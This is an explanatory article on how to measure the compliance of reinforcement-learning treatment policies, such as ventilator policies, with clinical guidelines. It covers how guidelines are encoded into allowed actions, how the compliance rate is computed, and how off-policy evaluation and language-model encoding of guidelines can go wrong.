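# Measuring how often a learned treatment policy follows a clinical guideline

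## What does it mean for a learned treatment policy to comply with a guideline?

A treatment policy assigns a probability to each available treatment, depending on the patient's condition. Researchers now use computers to learn such policies from hospital records, for instance in intensive care, where staff and monitors document a patient's condition around the clock. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies of this kind from 2010 to 2019, 17 of them from the last three years of that period. A learned policy complies with a clinical guideline when it picks a treatment that the guideline allows for that patient at that moment. Its compliance rate is the probability that it picks such a treatment, averaged over patients' conditions.

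### One patient, one decision every four hours

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) traced the treatment of two patients step by step to show how a learned policy called VentAI differs from the clinicians who treated them. One patient was an 82-year-old man in a recovery unit for heart surgery who needed a mechanical ventilator because of fluid around his lungs.

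Three ventilator settings matter here. Tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of the ideal body weight for the patient's height and sex. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath, in centimetres of water. The inspired oxygen fraction (FiO2) is the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes. Breaths that are too large, pressures that are too high and a PEEP that is too low can all injure the lungs, and too much oxygen is toxic. Peine and colleagues divided 72 hours of the patient's treatment into four-hour steps, with one decision about the settings at each step.

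The *state* is the description of the patient at one of these decision points. For VentAI, it comes from 44 features, including laboratory values and vital signs. A policy cannot react to anything the state leaves out, and its choices also depend a good deal on how researchers condense the measurements. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted the measurements of patients with sepsis (organ failure caused by infection) into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. They repeated the sorting four times from different random starting points, and the policies learned from the repeats chose the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time.

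An *action* is one treatment choice, here a combination of the three settings. Peine and colleagues split each setting into seven ranges, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 actions. The *policy* gives each action a probability in each state. Some policies put all the probability on one action, while others spread it over several. Liu and colleagues say a policy is like a clinical protocol but can use more detail about the individual patient.

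The clinicians also had a policy, in the sense that patients in a given state received some settings more often than others. Researchers call this the *behaviour policy* because it produced the behaviour in the records, and they can estimate it by counting how often patients in each state received each setting. In the 82-year-old's case, the clinicians changed the settings 5 times in 72 hours, whereas VentAI would have changed them 25 times.

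VentAI learned by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding good sequences of decisions when the reward may come only at the end. In this study the reward depended on survival, and a death counted as −100. A program that learns to control a simulated robot can try out actions and see what rewards follow, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that such exploration is not always feasible or safe with patients. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the program instead learns from a fixed set of existing records, without trying actions on anyone.

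To test whether a policy has learned more than the quirks of its training records, researchers set aside some patients' records, called *held-out data*, and use them only for evaluation. Peine and colleagues tested VentAI on 2,443 held-out episodes of ventilation and then on 25,086 episodes from a second database. Held-out data are still records of what clinicians did, so evaluating a policy on them does not involve using it to treat patients.

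### Why guidelines leave room for choice

*Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine, defines clinical practice guidelines as statements with recommendations for improving patient care, based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. The committee wanted guidelines to help clinicians and patients decide, and it rejected dictating one approach for everybody.

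ARDSNet's *Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Summary* (2008), a reference card from a US research network for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, lets the clinician choose any ventilator mode. The tidal volume starts at 8 ml/kg and is reduced by 1 ml/kg at a time, at intervals of no more than two hours, until it reaches 6. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) should be at least 5. The card also includes a table, marked "not required", that pairs PEEP with the fraction of inspired oxygen (FiO2). At an FiO2 of 0.5 the PEEP is 8 or 10, at 0.7 it is 10, 12 or 14, and on pure oxygen it is 18 to 24.

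The leeway exists partly because the evidence often does not single out one best setting. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 549 patients to a table with either lower or higher PEEP levels. All had a tidal volume goal of 6 ml/kg and a limit on the pressure in the lungs at the end of an inward breath. Outcomes were statistically similar under both tables, so the trial would not justify a guideline that required one of them.

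Often no such trial exists. According to Liu and colleagues, 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care are based on randomised trials, and many patients are too ill to enter one. The Institute of Medicine committee adds that evidence about patients with several diseases is often missing or inaccurate, and that many guidelines therefore do not address a significant number of the patients doctors see. Where evidence is lacking, a sensible guideline leaves the decision to the treating clinician.

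For a given state, a guideline typically defines an *allowed set* of actions, which may contain one action or dozens. Two policies can therefore both comply at every step without ever choosing the same settings.

### Why researchers measure compliance

Gottesman and colleagues explain that nobody wants to experiment with patients' lives before there is some evidence that a new treatment strategy may beat current practice. Researchers therefore do not start by treating patients with a policy and counting the survivors, although that is the obvious way to judge it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, still describes a field with many retrospective policies and few prospective tests of them.

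The remaining step, called off-policy evaluation, is to estimate from the old records how patients would have fared under the new policy. These estimates are fragile. For example, the 82-year-old man died within 90 days, but Peine and colleagues report a reward of +98 for VentAI's settings in his case. Nobody applied those settings to him, so the +98 must have been calculated from what happened to other patients.

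Estimates of how well a learned policy would perform can rest on very few patients. One common approach gives weight only to patients whose actual treatment matched what the policy would have done. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, the test data held 3,855 patients, of whom on average only 25 matched the learned policy throughout. Their stays were also shorter, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for patients in general. By one of the study's estimates, the best policy was never to give any treatment. The patients who had received none were less ill to begin with, and more of them lived.

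The same weakness in the records can also distort what a policy learns. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died. Because the algorithm had almost no data on what happens when such patients go untreated, it rated minimal treatment as the better option.

Checking a policy against a guideline avoids much of this problem. If the guideline calls for treatment in that state, then "minimal treatment" is outside the allowed set, and a researcher can see this without estimating anyone's chance of survival. The check requires the policy, a version of the guideline that a computer can apply, and a list of states. For each state, the researcher computes how much of the policy's probability falls on allowed actions. The average across states is the *compliance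 rate*, and one minus that average is the *violation rate*.

den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, report exactly such a figure for ventilator policies, and they keep it apart from their estimates of survival and from their measure of how many records those estimates draw on. They call it the probability of taking a "safe" action. In that phrase "safe" means that the action satisfies the guideline as the researchers encoded it, which is a narrower thing than safety for the patient.

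### Compliance, agreement with clinicians, and outcome

Studies of learned policies report figures on whether the policy does what the guideline allows, whether it does what the clinicians did, and whether its patients do better. A high figure on any of these sounds good, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

Agreement with clinicians is a common measure. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) includes a score for "behavioral mimicry", on the grounds that a policy resembling clinical practice is easier to interpret and accept. There is also a statistical argument for agreement, because the records contain little evidence about a policy that strays far from what clinicians do. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* lists the resulting low confidence in evaluations among the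 field's main difficulties. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what physicians have tried.

But clinicians do not always follow guidelines. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), which includes clinical and safety guidelines as constraints on learning, states that the behaviour policy need not satisfy them or be optimal. In the main database that Peine and colleagues used, the average tidal volume was 8.3 ml/kg, slightly above the ARDSNet card's starting value, which is then lowered to 6. That average is only weak evidence that clinicians departed from the guideline, since ARDSNet wrote its card for ARDS and many ventilated patients do not have it. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, and Peine and colleagues expect that practice has since moved closer to what VentAI recommends. Still, VentAI chose volumes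 between 5 and 7.5 ml/kg about three times as often as the clinicians did. For tidal volume, then, a policy that disagreed with the clinicians more often was moving towards the guideline.

Low agreement with clinicians does not show non-compliance either. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) reports that, on average, only 3% of clinicians' choices in a given patient state matched the action a standard learned policy recommended. That leaves about five observations per state, which is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the policy's outcomes. But the 3% figure is not evidence about whether a guideline would have allowed those actions. Even the clinicians' most common action in each state accounted for just 51.4% of their choices, so a policy that always chose it would still have differed from them nearly half the time.

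Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a learned policy's recommendations does not prove that those recommendations are best. Some researchers have plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the learned policy would have given. The plot tends to be U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues found the same shape for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and this, together with the way the researchers had grouped the doses, is enough to produce the U shape.

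An invented case shows how much the three answers can differ. Suppose a group of ventilated patients all need an FiO2 of 0.5, and the guideline allows them tidal volumes from 6 to 8 ml/kg with a PEEP of 8 or 10. They also have weak circulation, which high pressure in the chest makes worse, but the guideline makes no exception for that. Clinicians have usually given them 9 ml/kg with a PEEP of 8, and 30% of the patients have died.

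| Policy | Settings it picks | Does the guideline allow them? | Did clinicians usually choose them? | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 ml/kg, PEEP 10 | Yes | No | 33 |
| B | 9 ml/kg, PEEP 8 | No, the breaths are too large | Yes | 30 |
| C | 7 ml/kg, PEEP 5 | No, the PEEP is too low | No | 26 |

Policy A complies with the guideline every time in this group, but more patients die under it than died under the clinicians' care. Policy B makes the same decisions as the clinicians, so it departs from the guideline where they did and has the same outcomes. Policy C departs from the guideline and matches no clinician's practice, but it prevents four deaths per hundred patients.

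In a real study, most of the last column would be blank. Researchers could fill in the third column from the guideline and the policy alone, and the fourth from a count of what clinicians did. The records would show deaths under policy B, because patients actually received its settings. For A and C, researchers would have only a handful of atypical patients and the kind of estimate that once ranked "never treat" first. If policy C chose settings outside the allowed set and had a promising survival estimate, they could not tell from the records alone whether it improved on the guideline or repeated the mistake of the policies that withheld treatment from the sickest patients.

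## How does a written guideline become a set of allowed actions?

A computer can check a policy against a guideline only after somebody has turned the guideline's sentences and tables into exact conditions on numbers. Den Hengst and colleagues did this by hand for their ventilator policies, with help from medical experts. Some choices in this encoding, such as where one range of settings ends and the next begins, have little to do with medicine but still affect which settings count as compliant.

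### Ranges, clauses and how they combine

The encoding starts from a list of variables that describe either the patient, such as blood acidity, or the treatment, such as tidal volume. A *range* sets a lower and an upper bound for one variable. A *clause* is a group of ranges, and a state and an action together satisfy it if every variable in the clause lies within its range. Variables not in the clause can take any value.

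den Hengst and colleagues allow an action if it satisfies at least one clause. With s for the state, a for the action and φ1 to φn for the clauses, the rule is:

C(a | s) = 1 if s and a satisfy φ1 or φ2 or … or φn, and 0 otherwise.

The allowed set for a state consists of all the actions for which C is 1. Joining the clauses with "or" preserves the leeway that guidelines give clinicians. But a limit that must always hold cannot be a separate clause, because an action could break the limit and still qualify through another clause. The encoder has to repeat the limit in every clause.

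### From a ventilation protocol to a table of limits

The guideline in the study is the lung-protective strategy from an ARDSNet trial that compared smaller breaths with larger ones. Patients in the small-breath group started at a tidal volume of 6 ml/kg, according to Wiki Journal Club's *ARDSNet*, and den Hengst and colleagues list "6 (initial)" as the original value. In ARDSNet's later reference card, the tidal volume starts at 8 ml/kg and is reduced in steps to 6. The encoded limit is looser than both because it allows any tidal volume up to 8.5 ml/kg.

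The researchers relaxed some of the guideline's bounds after consulting clinicians, because they consider a guideline a set of recommendations rather than a strict directive. The new limit is just above the average of 8.4 ml/kg in their data. A limit of 6 ml/kg would have put typical practice outside the guideline. The encoding has no lower limit, although ARDSNet's card sets a minimum of 4 ml/kg.

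The strategy's table of FiO2 and PEEP settings needed a different kind of translation. It lists single pairs of values, so it does not settle what to do at an FiO2 of 0.35. den Hengst and colleagues widened the pairs into ranges:

| Original pairs (FiO2 / PEEP) | Encoded FiO2 | Encoded PEEP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 5, 0.4 / 5 | 0.3 to below 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 / 8, 0.5 / 8 | 0.4 to below 0.6 | 4 to 8 |
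| 0.5 / 10, 0.6 / 10 | 0.5 to below 0.7 | 8 to 10 |
| 0.7 / 10, 12 or 14 | 0.7 to below 0.8 | 10 to 14 |
| 0.8 / 14 | 0.8 to below 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.9 / 14, 16 or 18 | 0.9 to below 1.0 | 14 to 18 |
| 1.0 / 18, 20, 22 or 24 | 1.0 | 18 to 24 |

An action must match one of these rows and also keep the tidal volume at or below 8.5.

The encoding is stricter than the ARDSNet table, because it treats any pair outside the ranges as a violation, while ARDSNet marks its pairs "not required". The card also has a second table with higher pressures, where an FiO2 of 0.4 goes with a PEEP of 14 or 16. Patients did about equally well under both tables in the trial summarised by NHLBI. The encoding includes only the lower-pressure table, so a policy that followed the other would score badly for a defensible choice. Adding the second table's rows as further clauses would allow both.

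### How 343 actions became 72

Like VentAI, the policy picks one of seven bins for each setting rather than an exact value such as 7.2 ml/kg. The tidal-volume bins are 2.5 ml/kg wide up to 15 ml/kg, and the last bin covers everything above that. The PEEP bins start at 0, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and the FiO2 bins start at 20%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. Den Hengst and colleagues checked all 343 combinations of bins against the clauses and found that 72 were allowed.

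When a bin straddles a limit, the encoder has to allow the whole bin or none of it. For example, the bin from 7.5 to 10 ml/kg contains 8, which satisfies the limit of 8.5, and 9.5, which does not.

The study's choice can be inferred from its total of 72 allowed actions. The tidal-volume limit is the same in every clause, so the number of allowed actions equals the number of allowed tidal-volume bins times the number of allowed pairs of FiO2 and PEEP bins. In the study's plots, a fully compliant policy picks from four tidal-volume bins and 18 such pairs. These account for all 72 actions (4 × 18), so no other bins or pairs can be allowed.

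The bin from 7.5 to 10 is one of the four, so the limit of 8.5 works like a limit of 10. In the same plots, 13,639 of the clinicians' 28,261 decisions in the test data, or 48%, fall in this bin. If the researchers had excluded this bin, none of those decisions could have complied, and only 54 allowed actions would have remained.

The 18 pairs also differ from the written ranges. In the table below, the middle column lists the PEEP bins that contain at least one setting the written ranges permit, and the last column lists the bins the study must have allowed.

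| FiO2 bin | PEEP bins that overlap the written ranges | PEEP bins among the 72 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | none | below 7 |
| 30% to 35% | 5 to 7 | below 7 |
| 35% to 40% | 5 to 7 | below 9 |
| 40% to 45% | below 9 | below 9 |
| 45% to 50% | below 9 | below 11 |
| 50% to 55% | below 11 | 7 to 11 |
| 55% and above | all | 7 to 11 |

The middle column totals 19 pairs, which would give 76 actions. That is close to 72, but only 12 pairs appear in both columns. The six that appear only in the last column all touch a written range exactly at the edge of a bin. For example, the lowest FiO2 bin stops just short of the written minimum of 30%. This looks more like a result of how the program compared boundaries than a clinical decision.

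The bottom row matters most for very sick patients. ARDSNet pairs pure oxygen with a PEEP of at least 18, but that combination is not among the 72 actions. Pure oxygen with a PEEP of 8 is among them, although it appears in neither ARDSNet table. The top FiO2 bin covers four rows of the original table, so no single judgment could be right for all four.

A stricter encoder could allow a bin only if every setting in it satisfies the written ranges, but only 12 of the 343 actions would pass. Researchers can largely avoid bins that fall only partly within the ranges by placing bin edges at the guideline's limits, for instance at 8.5 ml/kg.

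### Why targets for the patient became rewards

The guideline also sets targets for the patient's condition, and den Hengst and colleagues encoded four of them. Plateau pressure, the pressure in the lungs during a pause after inhalation, should not exceed 30. Blood pH should be between 7.2 and 7.5, a slightly wider range than the original 7.3 to 7.45. Oxygen saturation should be at least 88%, without the original upper bound of 95%. The breathing rate should not exceed 35 breaths a minute. ARDSNet treats the breathing rate as a ventilator setting, but the learned policy does not control it, so here it counts as part of the patient's condition.

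These targets work poorly as rules for prohibiting actions. Many patients are already outside them when ventilation starts, so every available action would then count as a violation. Most of the measurements, such as blood pH, also respond only indirectly or after a delay to the settings a policy can choose, such as tidal volume.

den Hengst and colleagues therefore gave the learning program a small extra reward for moving patients towards the targets. They compute the share of targets that a state meets and multiply it by a constant, c, to get a value for the state. After each step, the program receives the new state's value, slightly discounted, minus the old state's value. With c = 1, a patient who goes from two targets out of four to three earns the program about 0.25. If the patient slips back, the program loses about the same amount. Because gains and losses cancel in this way, the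 extra reward does not change which policy is best. It can only help the program find that policy sooner.

It did not help in the study because the states in the data already met 97.8% of the targets on average, so there was little to learn from them.

The compliance rate counts only actions, so it doesn't measure whether a patient meets any of the four targets. A policy that keeps to the 72 allowed actions scores 100% even if the patient's plateau pressure stays at 40.

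### Rules that depend on the patient

This study allows the same 72 actions for every patient at every moment, whereas ARDSNet's instructions depend more on the patient's condition. If the plateau pressure exceeds 30, the clinician should reduce the tidal volume in steps of 1 ml/kg, down to 4 if necessary. If a patient's breaths pile up and the pressure is below 30, the clinician may raise the tidal volume to 7 or 8. If the blood remains dangerously acidic even at the maximum breathing rate, the clinician may increase the tidal volume and exceed the pressure target.

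The formal framework can express such rules because a clause may contain ranges for the patient as well as for the treatment. A simple version might be "plateau pressure at most 30 and tidal volume at most 8.5, or plateau pressure above 30 and tidal volume at most 6". A tidal volume of 8 would then comply only if the patient's plateau pressure is at most 30.

Without such conditions, a policy that gave everybody the same allowed settings would score 100%. ARDSNet's FiO2 and PEEP pairs are also meant to reach an oxygen goal, but the encoding checks only whether the two settings form an allowed pair. A patient whose oxygen saturation has fallen to 80% can therefore remain on an FiO2 of 0.3 and a PEEP of 5 without a violation.

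### States without advice and clauses that conflict

ARDSNet wrote its card for ARDS, but den Hengst and colleagues apply the strategy to ventilated patients in general because, they argue, clinical practice has since extended it to all of them. A researcher who disagreed would treat many states as outside the guideline.

Under the any-clause rule, an uncovered state has no allowed actions, because no clause applies. Whoever encodes the guideline can instead allow every action there or leave such states out of the average. Suppose a guideline covers 600 of 1,000 states, and a policy complies in 480 of those. Its compliance rate is 48% if every action is forbidden in the other 400 states, 88% if every action is allowed, and 80% if those states are left out. The policy is the same in all three cases, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they handled uncovered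 states.

A guideline can also cover a patient without naming a treatment. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) defines a "decision flow" as a series of conditions and actions that leads to a clinical decision, and notes that a valid flow may end in a diagnostic test or an eligibility criterion. If a policy can choose only ventilator settings or drug doses, an instruction to order a test gives it no allowed action.

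When clauses disagree, the any-clause rule allows an action if at least one of them permits it. At an FiO2 of 0.5, one row of the encoded table permits a PEEP of 4 to 8 and the next permits 8 to 10, so together they permit 4 to 10. If an action had to satisfy both rows, only a PEEP of 8 would be allowed.

When guidelines or clauses differ, it is often right to allow any action that at least one of them recommends. Bhatt and Zitnik describe a British and a Brazilian guideline that reach the same advice on a blood test for heart damage through different steps. A check against only one of them would count the other's steps as mistakes. But this rule is dangerous when one clause recommends a drug and another forbids it, for instance in patients with kidney failure. The first clause would still allow the drug, so whoever encodes the guideline has to write the exception into that clause: "has the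 disease and does not have kidney failure".

An allowed action can also be unavailable to a policy. In certain states, some of the policies that den Hengst and colleagues tested gave zero probability to all 72 allowed actions. When an action filter removed the forbidden actions, these policies had nothing left to choose from, so a fallback policy that imitated the clinicians chose instead. The fallback policy could pick forbidden actions, so these versions did not reach full compliance.

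### Rules about order and timing

On ARDSNet's card, a tidal volume of 8 ml/kg is only the starting value. The encoded limit of 8.5 ignores timing, so 8 ml/kg counts as compliant on the third day as well as in the first hour. Timing also matters for weaning (taking a patient off the ventilator). Clinicians should test daily whether the patient can breathe alone, but only if FiO2 and PEEP are no higher than the day before.

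Checking such rules requires a history, which researchers can provide by adding the previous settings and the time since the last change to the state. Even then, a policy that makes one decision every four hours cannot follow an instruction to adjust the tidal volume at least every two hours.

den Hengst and colleagues left timing out of the ventilator study, but in other work they use a logic with terms such as "always" and "until". A program converts each rule into an automaton, a small diagram of situations with arrows between them. Take the rule that a patient must never receive a drug after an allergic reaction. Its automaton needs one situation for "no reaction so far" and another for "reaction seen". Once a patient has moved to the second, there is no way back, and the drug is no longer in the allowed set. The automaton reduces a long history to the one fact that matters for the rule.

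If a nurse records an allergy by mistake, every later dose of the drug counts as a violation. Fixed limits do not affect the score in this way.

### Missing measurements and mixed clusters

A rule about plateau pressure depends on good measurements of it, but 80.1% of the plateau pressure values in the ventilation data were initially missing, as were 93.9% of the pH values. den Hengst and colleagues filled most of the gaps by carrying earlier measurements forward, for up to eight hours for plateau pressure and until the next measurement for pH. They estimated the remaining values from the five most similar records. If the encoding had tied the tidal volume to pH, decisions could have been judged using an old blood test or an estimate based on other patients' blood tests.

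About a quarter of the tidal volume and PEEP settings were still missing after the researchers carried earlier values forward, so they estimated these from similar records as well. Some of the clinicians' choices in the data are therefore estimates, which makes the clinicians' own compliance rate less certain.

Some systems treat anything unrecorded as false instead of estimating missing values. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* that their own system does this. One of their example rules is to offer a particular scan to people who have an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice. If nobody recorded whether the patient had jaundice, the system applies the rule as though a doctor had ruled jaundice out.

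Rules are also harder to apply when states are clusters of similar patient conditions, like the 650 in the ventilator study. A cluster with an average plateau pressure of 29 may contain many patients above 30, so a rule with a threshold at 30 would apply to only some of its members. Whoever encodes the rule could apply it to the average, but this hides violations. They could instead allow only actions that suit every member, but this can leave very few actions or none. Researchers can also check each patient's own measurements and use the cluster only to look up what the policy would do. The ventilator study did not face this problem for actions, because its allowed set is the same in every cluster.

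### How often encodings go wrong

Encoding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it for many years. The scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that older systems that searched breast cancer guidelines for linguistic patterns found 72% to 80% of what they should have. It also reports 77% accuracy for language models, falling to between 29% and 40% on complex items. The figures for the two kinds of system come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly. The drop on complex items is more informative, because rules with several conditions most need exact encoding.

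Gupta and colleagues tested how well a recent language model, Claude Opus 4.5, could translate cancer guidelines into rules. The guidelines came from NICE, which issues them for England and Wales. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, such as "the patient has" or "offer the patient", and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text. For lung cancer, they judged 54.8% of the translations correct on average. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step reached 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model did better on pancreatic cancer, but the worked examples in its instructions came from that guideline.

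Most of the errors were omissions, such as leaving out the word "urgent" or saying that a patient needed surveillance without specifying for what. The model rarely invented content. An omission can be hard to notice because the rule still looks sensible, but it changes the set of allowed actions. Without "urgent", a policy that orders a routine scan counts as compliant. If the model omits a criterion for which patients the rule covers, the rule applies to patients it was not meant for.

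The model also had trouble representing the order of steps. Given the advice to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, it consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step. It produced no rule for other passages, such as the recommendation that every regional cancer network should have rapid access to a certain kind of scan. That omission is harmless here because no decision about a single patient could follow or violate that recommendation.

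Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 short patient descriptions written by oncologists. On average, 89% of the resulting recommendations were correct, but the system found only 77% of those it should have made. The missing recommendations matter more for a compliance check, because a policy that follows the guideline is counted as violating it when the recommended treatment is absent from the allowed set. The researchers attribute most of these errors to the patient facts the model extracted, not to the rules. The descriptions also triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest went untested.

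Another approach is to have a language model apply the written guideline to each patient, without first turning it into rules. This avoids errors in writing the rules, but researchers can no longer inspect a fixed set of allowed actions before they score a policy. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a sample of a language model's recommendations. They found 95% consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. In 30% of the cases, the model had left out clinically important information.

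Even an accurate translation of a guideline into allowed actions will carry over any errors in the guideline. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes how language models reviewed 28 recently updated cancer guidelines and flagged inconsistencies in most of them. One was a mistake in the formula for a leukaemia risk score, which could lead a doctor to classify a high-risk patient as low-risk and choose a different first treatment. A program would apply the formula as printed, even where a clinician might notice that the result looks odd.

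Gupta and colleagues conclude that experts must still review the rules before anyone can use them safely. Hand-written encodings need the same scrutiny, and running the guideline's own examples through them is a good start. If the ventilator study's 72 actions are the ones its plots imply, this test would have exposed the problem at high oxygen levels, because ARDSNet's own settings for pure oxygen would have failed.

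## How is the compliance rate calculated?

The calculation has two steps. The first is to take one state and add up the probabilities that the policy gives to the allowed actions there:

c(s) = Σ π(a | s), summed over the actions a in the allowed set for state s.

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The second step is to average over the states:

C = Σ d(s) c(s), summed over all states s.

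The weights d(s) add up to 1 and set how much each state counts. Den Hengst's doctoral thesis *Learning to Behave*, which includes the ventilator study as a chapter, gives every state the same weight by dividing the sum of the c(s) values by the number of states. C on its own is the overall rate, while C(a | s) in the encoding only marks a single action as allowed.

Neither step requires patients' outcomes. When the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, anyone with the policy's probabilities and the encoded rules can calculate c(s) exactly by hand. The only sampling error comes from the weights, if they are estimated from a sample of patients.

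### Three states and four actions

As an invented example, a policy chooses only the tidal volume, from 4, 6, 8 or 10 ml/kg. The two-part rule from the discussion of encoding allows at most 8.5 ml/kg if the plateau pressure is 30 or lower, and at most 6 ml/kg if it is higher. The table shows the policy's probabilities, with forbidden actions in bold.

| State | Weight d(s) | 4 ml/kg | 6 ml/kg | 8 ml/kg | 10 ml/kg | c(s) |
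|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau pressure 22 | 0.5 | 7% | 20% | 53% | **20%** | 80% |
| Plateau pressure 28 | 0.3 | 9% | 64% | 24% | **3%** | 97% |
| Plateau pressure 34 | 0.2 | 3% | 24% | **64%** | **9%** | 27% |

The overall rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.745, or about 75%. Patients with a plateau pressure of 34 make up a fifth of the weight but account for more than half of the violations. Readers cannot tell from the overall rate alone that the policy gives these patients a forbidden setting almost three quarters of the time, so c(s) is worth publishing for important groups of states as well.

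If the policy can choose any value on a continuous scale, the sum in the first step becomes an integral. Suppose a policy draws the tidal volume from a normal distribution with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the guideline's only limit is a maximum of 8.5. Then c(s) is the area under the curve below 8.5, which is about 84%. The integral is easy to compute for one setting, or for several if the policy draws each independently and each has its own fixed range.

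The calculation is harder when the limits depend on each other, as they do for FiO2 and PEEP. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, need the same quantity for control problems in general and note that the integral usually has no exact solution. One can estimate it by drawing actions and counting how many are allowed, but a small error requires many draws. Stolz and colleagues also use boxes to bound the answer. The probability inside a box that fits within the allowed region is a lower bound on c(s), and the probability inside a box that encloses the region is an upper bound.

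### The same action values, scored two ways

Many learning programs do not produce probabilities directly. They produce an action value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A *deterministic* policy always picks the action with the highest value. A *stochastic* policy spreads its choices, often with the softmax formula that den Hengst uses in the thesis:

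π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / T), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

The *temperature* T controls how evenly the choices are spread across actions. At T = 10, an action whose value is 10 points higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At T = 5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at T = 50 only 1.2 times.

The probabilities in the worked example come from this formula with T = 10. At a plateau pressure of 22, the action values for 4, 6, 8 and 10 ml/kg are 50, 60, 70 and 60. At 28 they are 50, 70, 60 and 40, and at 34 they are 40, 60, 70 and 50. A deterministic policy with the same values picks 8, 6 and 8 ml/kg at these three pressures. It always picks the same action in a given state, so c(s) is either 1 or 0. Here c(s) is 1, 1 and 0, and the overall rate is 80%, compared with 75% for the stochastic policy.

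| Temperature | c(s) at pressure 22 | c(s) at pressure 28 | c(s) at pressure 34 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (deterministic) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | above 99% | 12% | 77% |
| 10 | 80% | 97% | 27% | 75% |
| 50 | 75% | 82% | 45% | 71% |
| Very high (uniform choice) | 75% | 75% | 50% | 70% |

A higher temperature lowers compliance in the first two states, where the best-rated action is allowed, and raises it in the third, where the best-rated action is forbidden. The overall rate falls because the first two states have most of the weight. If a program had mostly learned to prefer forbidden actions, a higher temperature would raise its compliance rate even though it had learned nothing more about the guideline. A stochastic policy's compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

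*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter, although it compares policies with clinicians' choices rather than with a guideline. A policy from a standard learning method agreed with the clinicians in 68.7% of cases, but the average probability it gave to the clinician's action was only 57.4%. For a modified method, the figures were 64.2% and 56.8%. The standard method therefore leads by 4.5 percentage points on the first score and 0.6 on the second. The modified method's policy also concentrated its probability on fewer actions, as a lower temperature would.

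Researchers may prefer a stochastic policy for reasons unrelated to the guideline. In the ventilator study, the deterministic policies matched so few patient records that some estimates of their outcomes were impossible. The stochastic policies did better because they gave some probability to many actions.

The choice also affects what happens if researchers add an action filter after learning. The filter divides the probability of each allowed action by c(s), so that these probabilities add up to 1. At a plateau pressure of 34, the stochastic policy would then pick 6 ml/kg 88% of the time and 4 ml/kg 12% of the time. For the deterministic policy, c(s) is 0 in that state, so the division is impossible and the fallback policy picks the action.

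Researchers also need to say whether they score the policy's choices before or after a fallback corrects them. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports a "safety rate", the fraction of steps that pass rule-based constraints without fallback. Suppose the rules reject 10 of 100 choices and the fallback replaces all 10 with allowed actions. The safety rate is then 90%, but the compliance rate of the whole system is 100% because every patient received an allowed treatment.

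### What guessing would score

In the ventilator study, a policy that picks uniformly at random from the 343 actions complies 21% of the time, because 72 of the actions are allowed in every state. In the worked example, random choice scores 70% (last row of the temperature table), because the rule allows three of the four actions in two states and two of the four in the third. The stochastic policy's 75% is therefore only slightly better than random choice, though the same score would be far better than random choice in the ventilator study.

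The random baseline B is the share of actions allowed in each state, averaged over states with the same weights d(s) as the compliance rate C. Researchers should report B and the average size of the allowed set next to the compliance rate. They could also calculate how much of the gap between random choice and full compliance a policy closes, which is (C − B) / (1 − B). This is 15% for the stochastic policy in the worked example, and a compliance rate of 75% in the ventilator study would give 68%.

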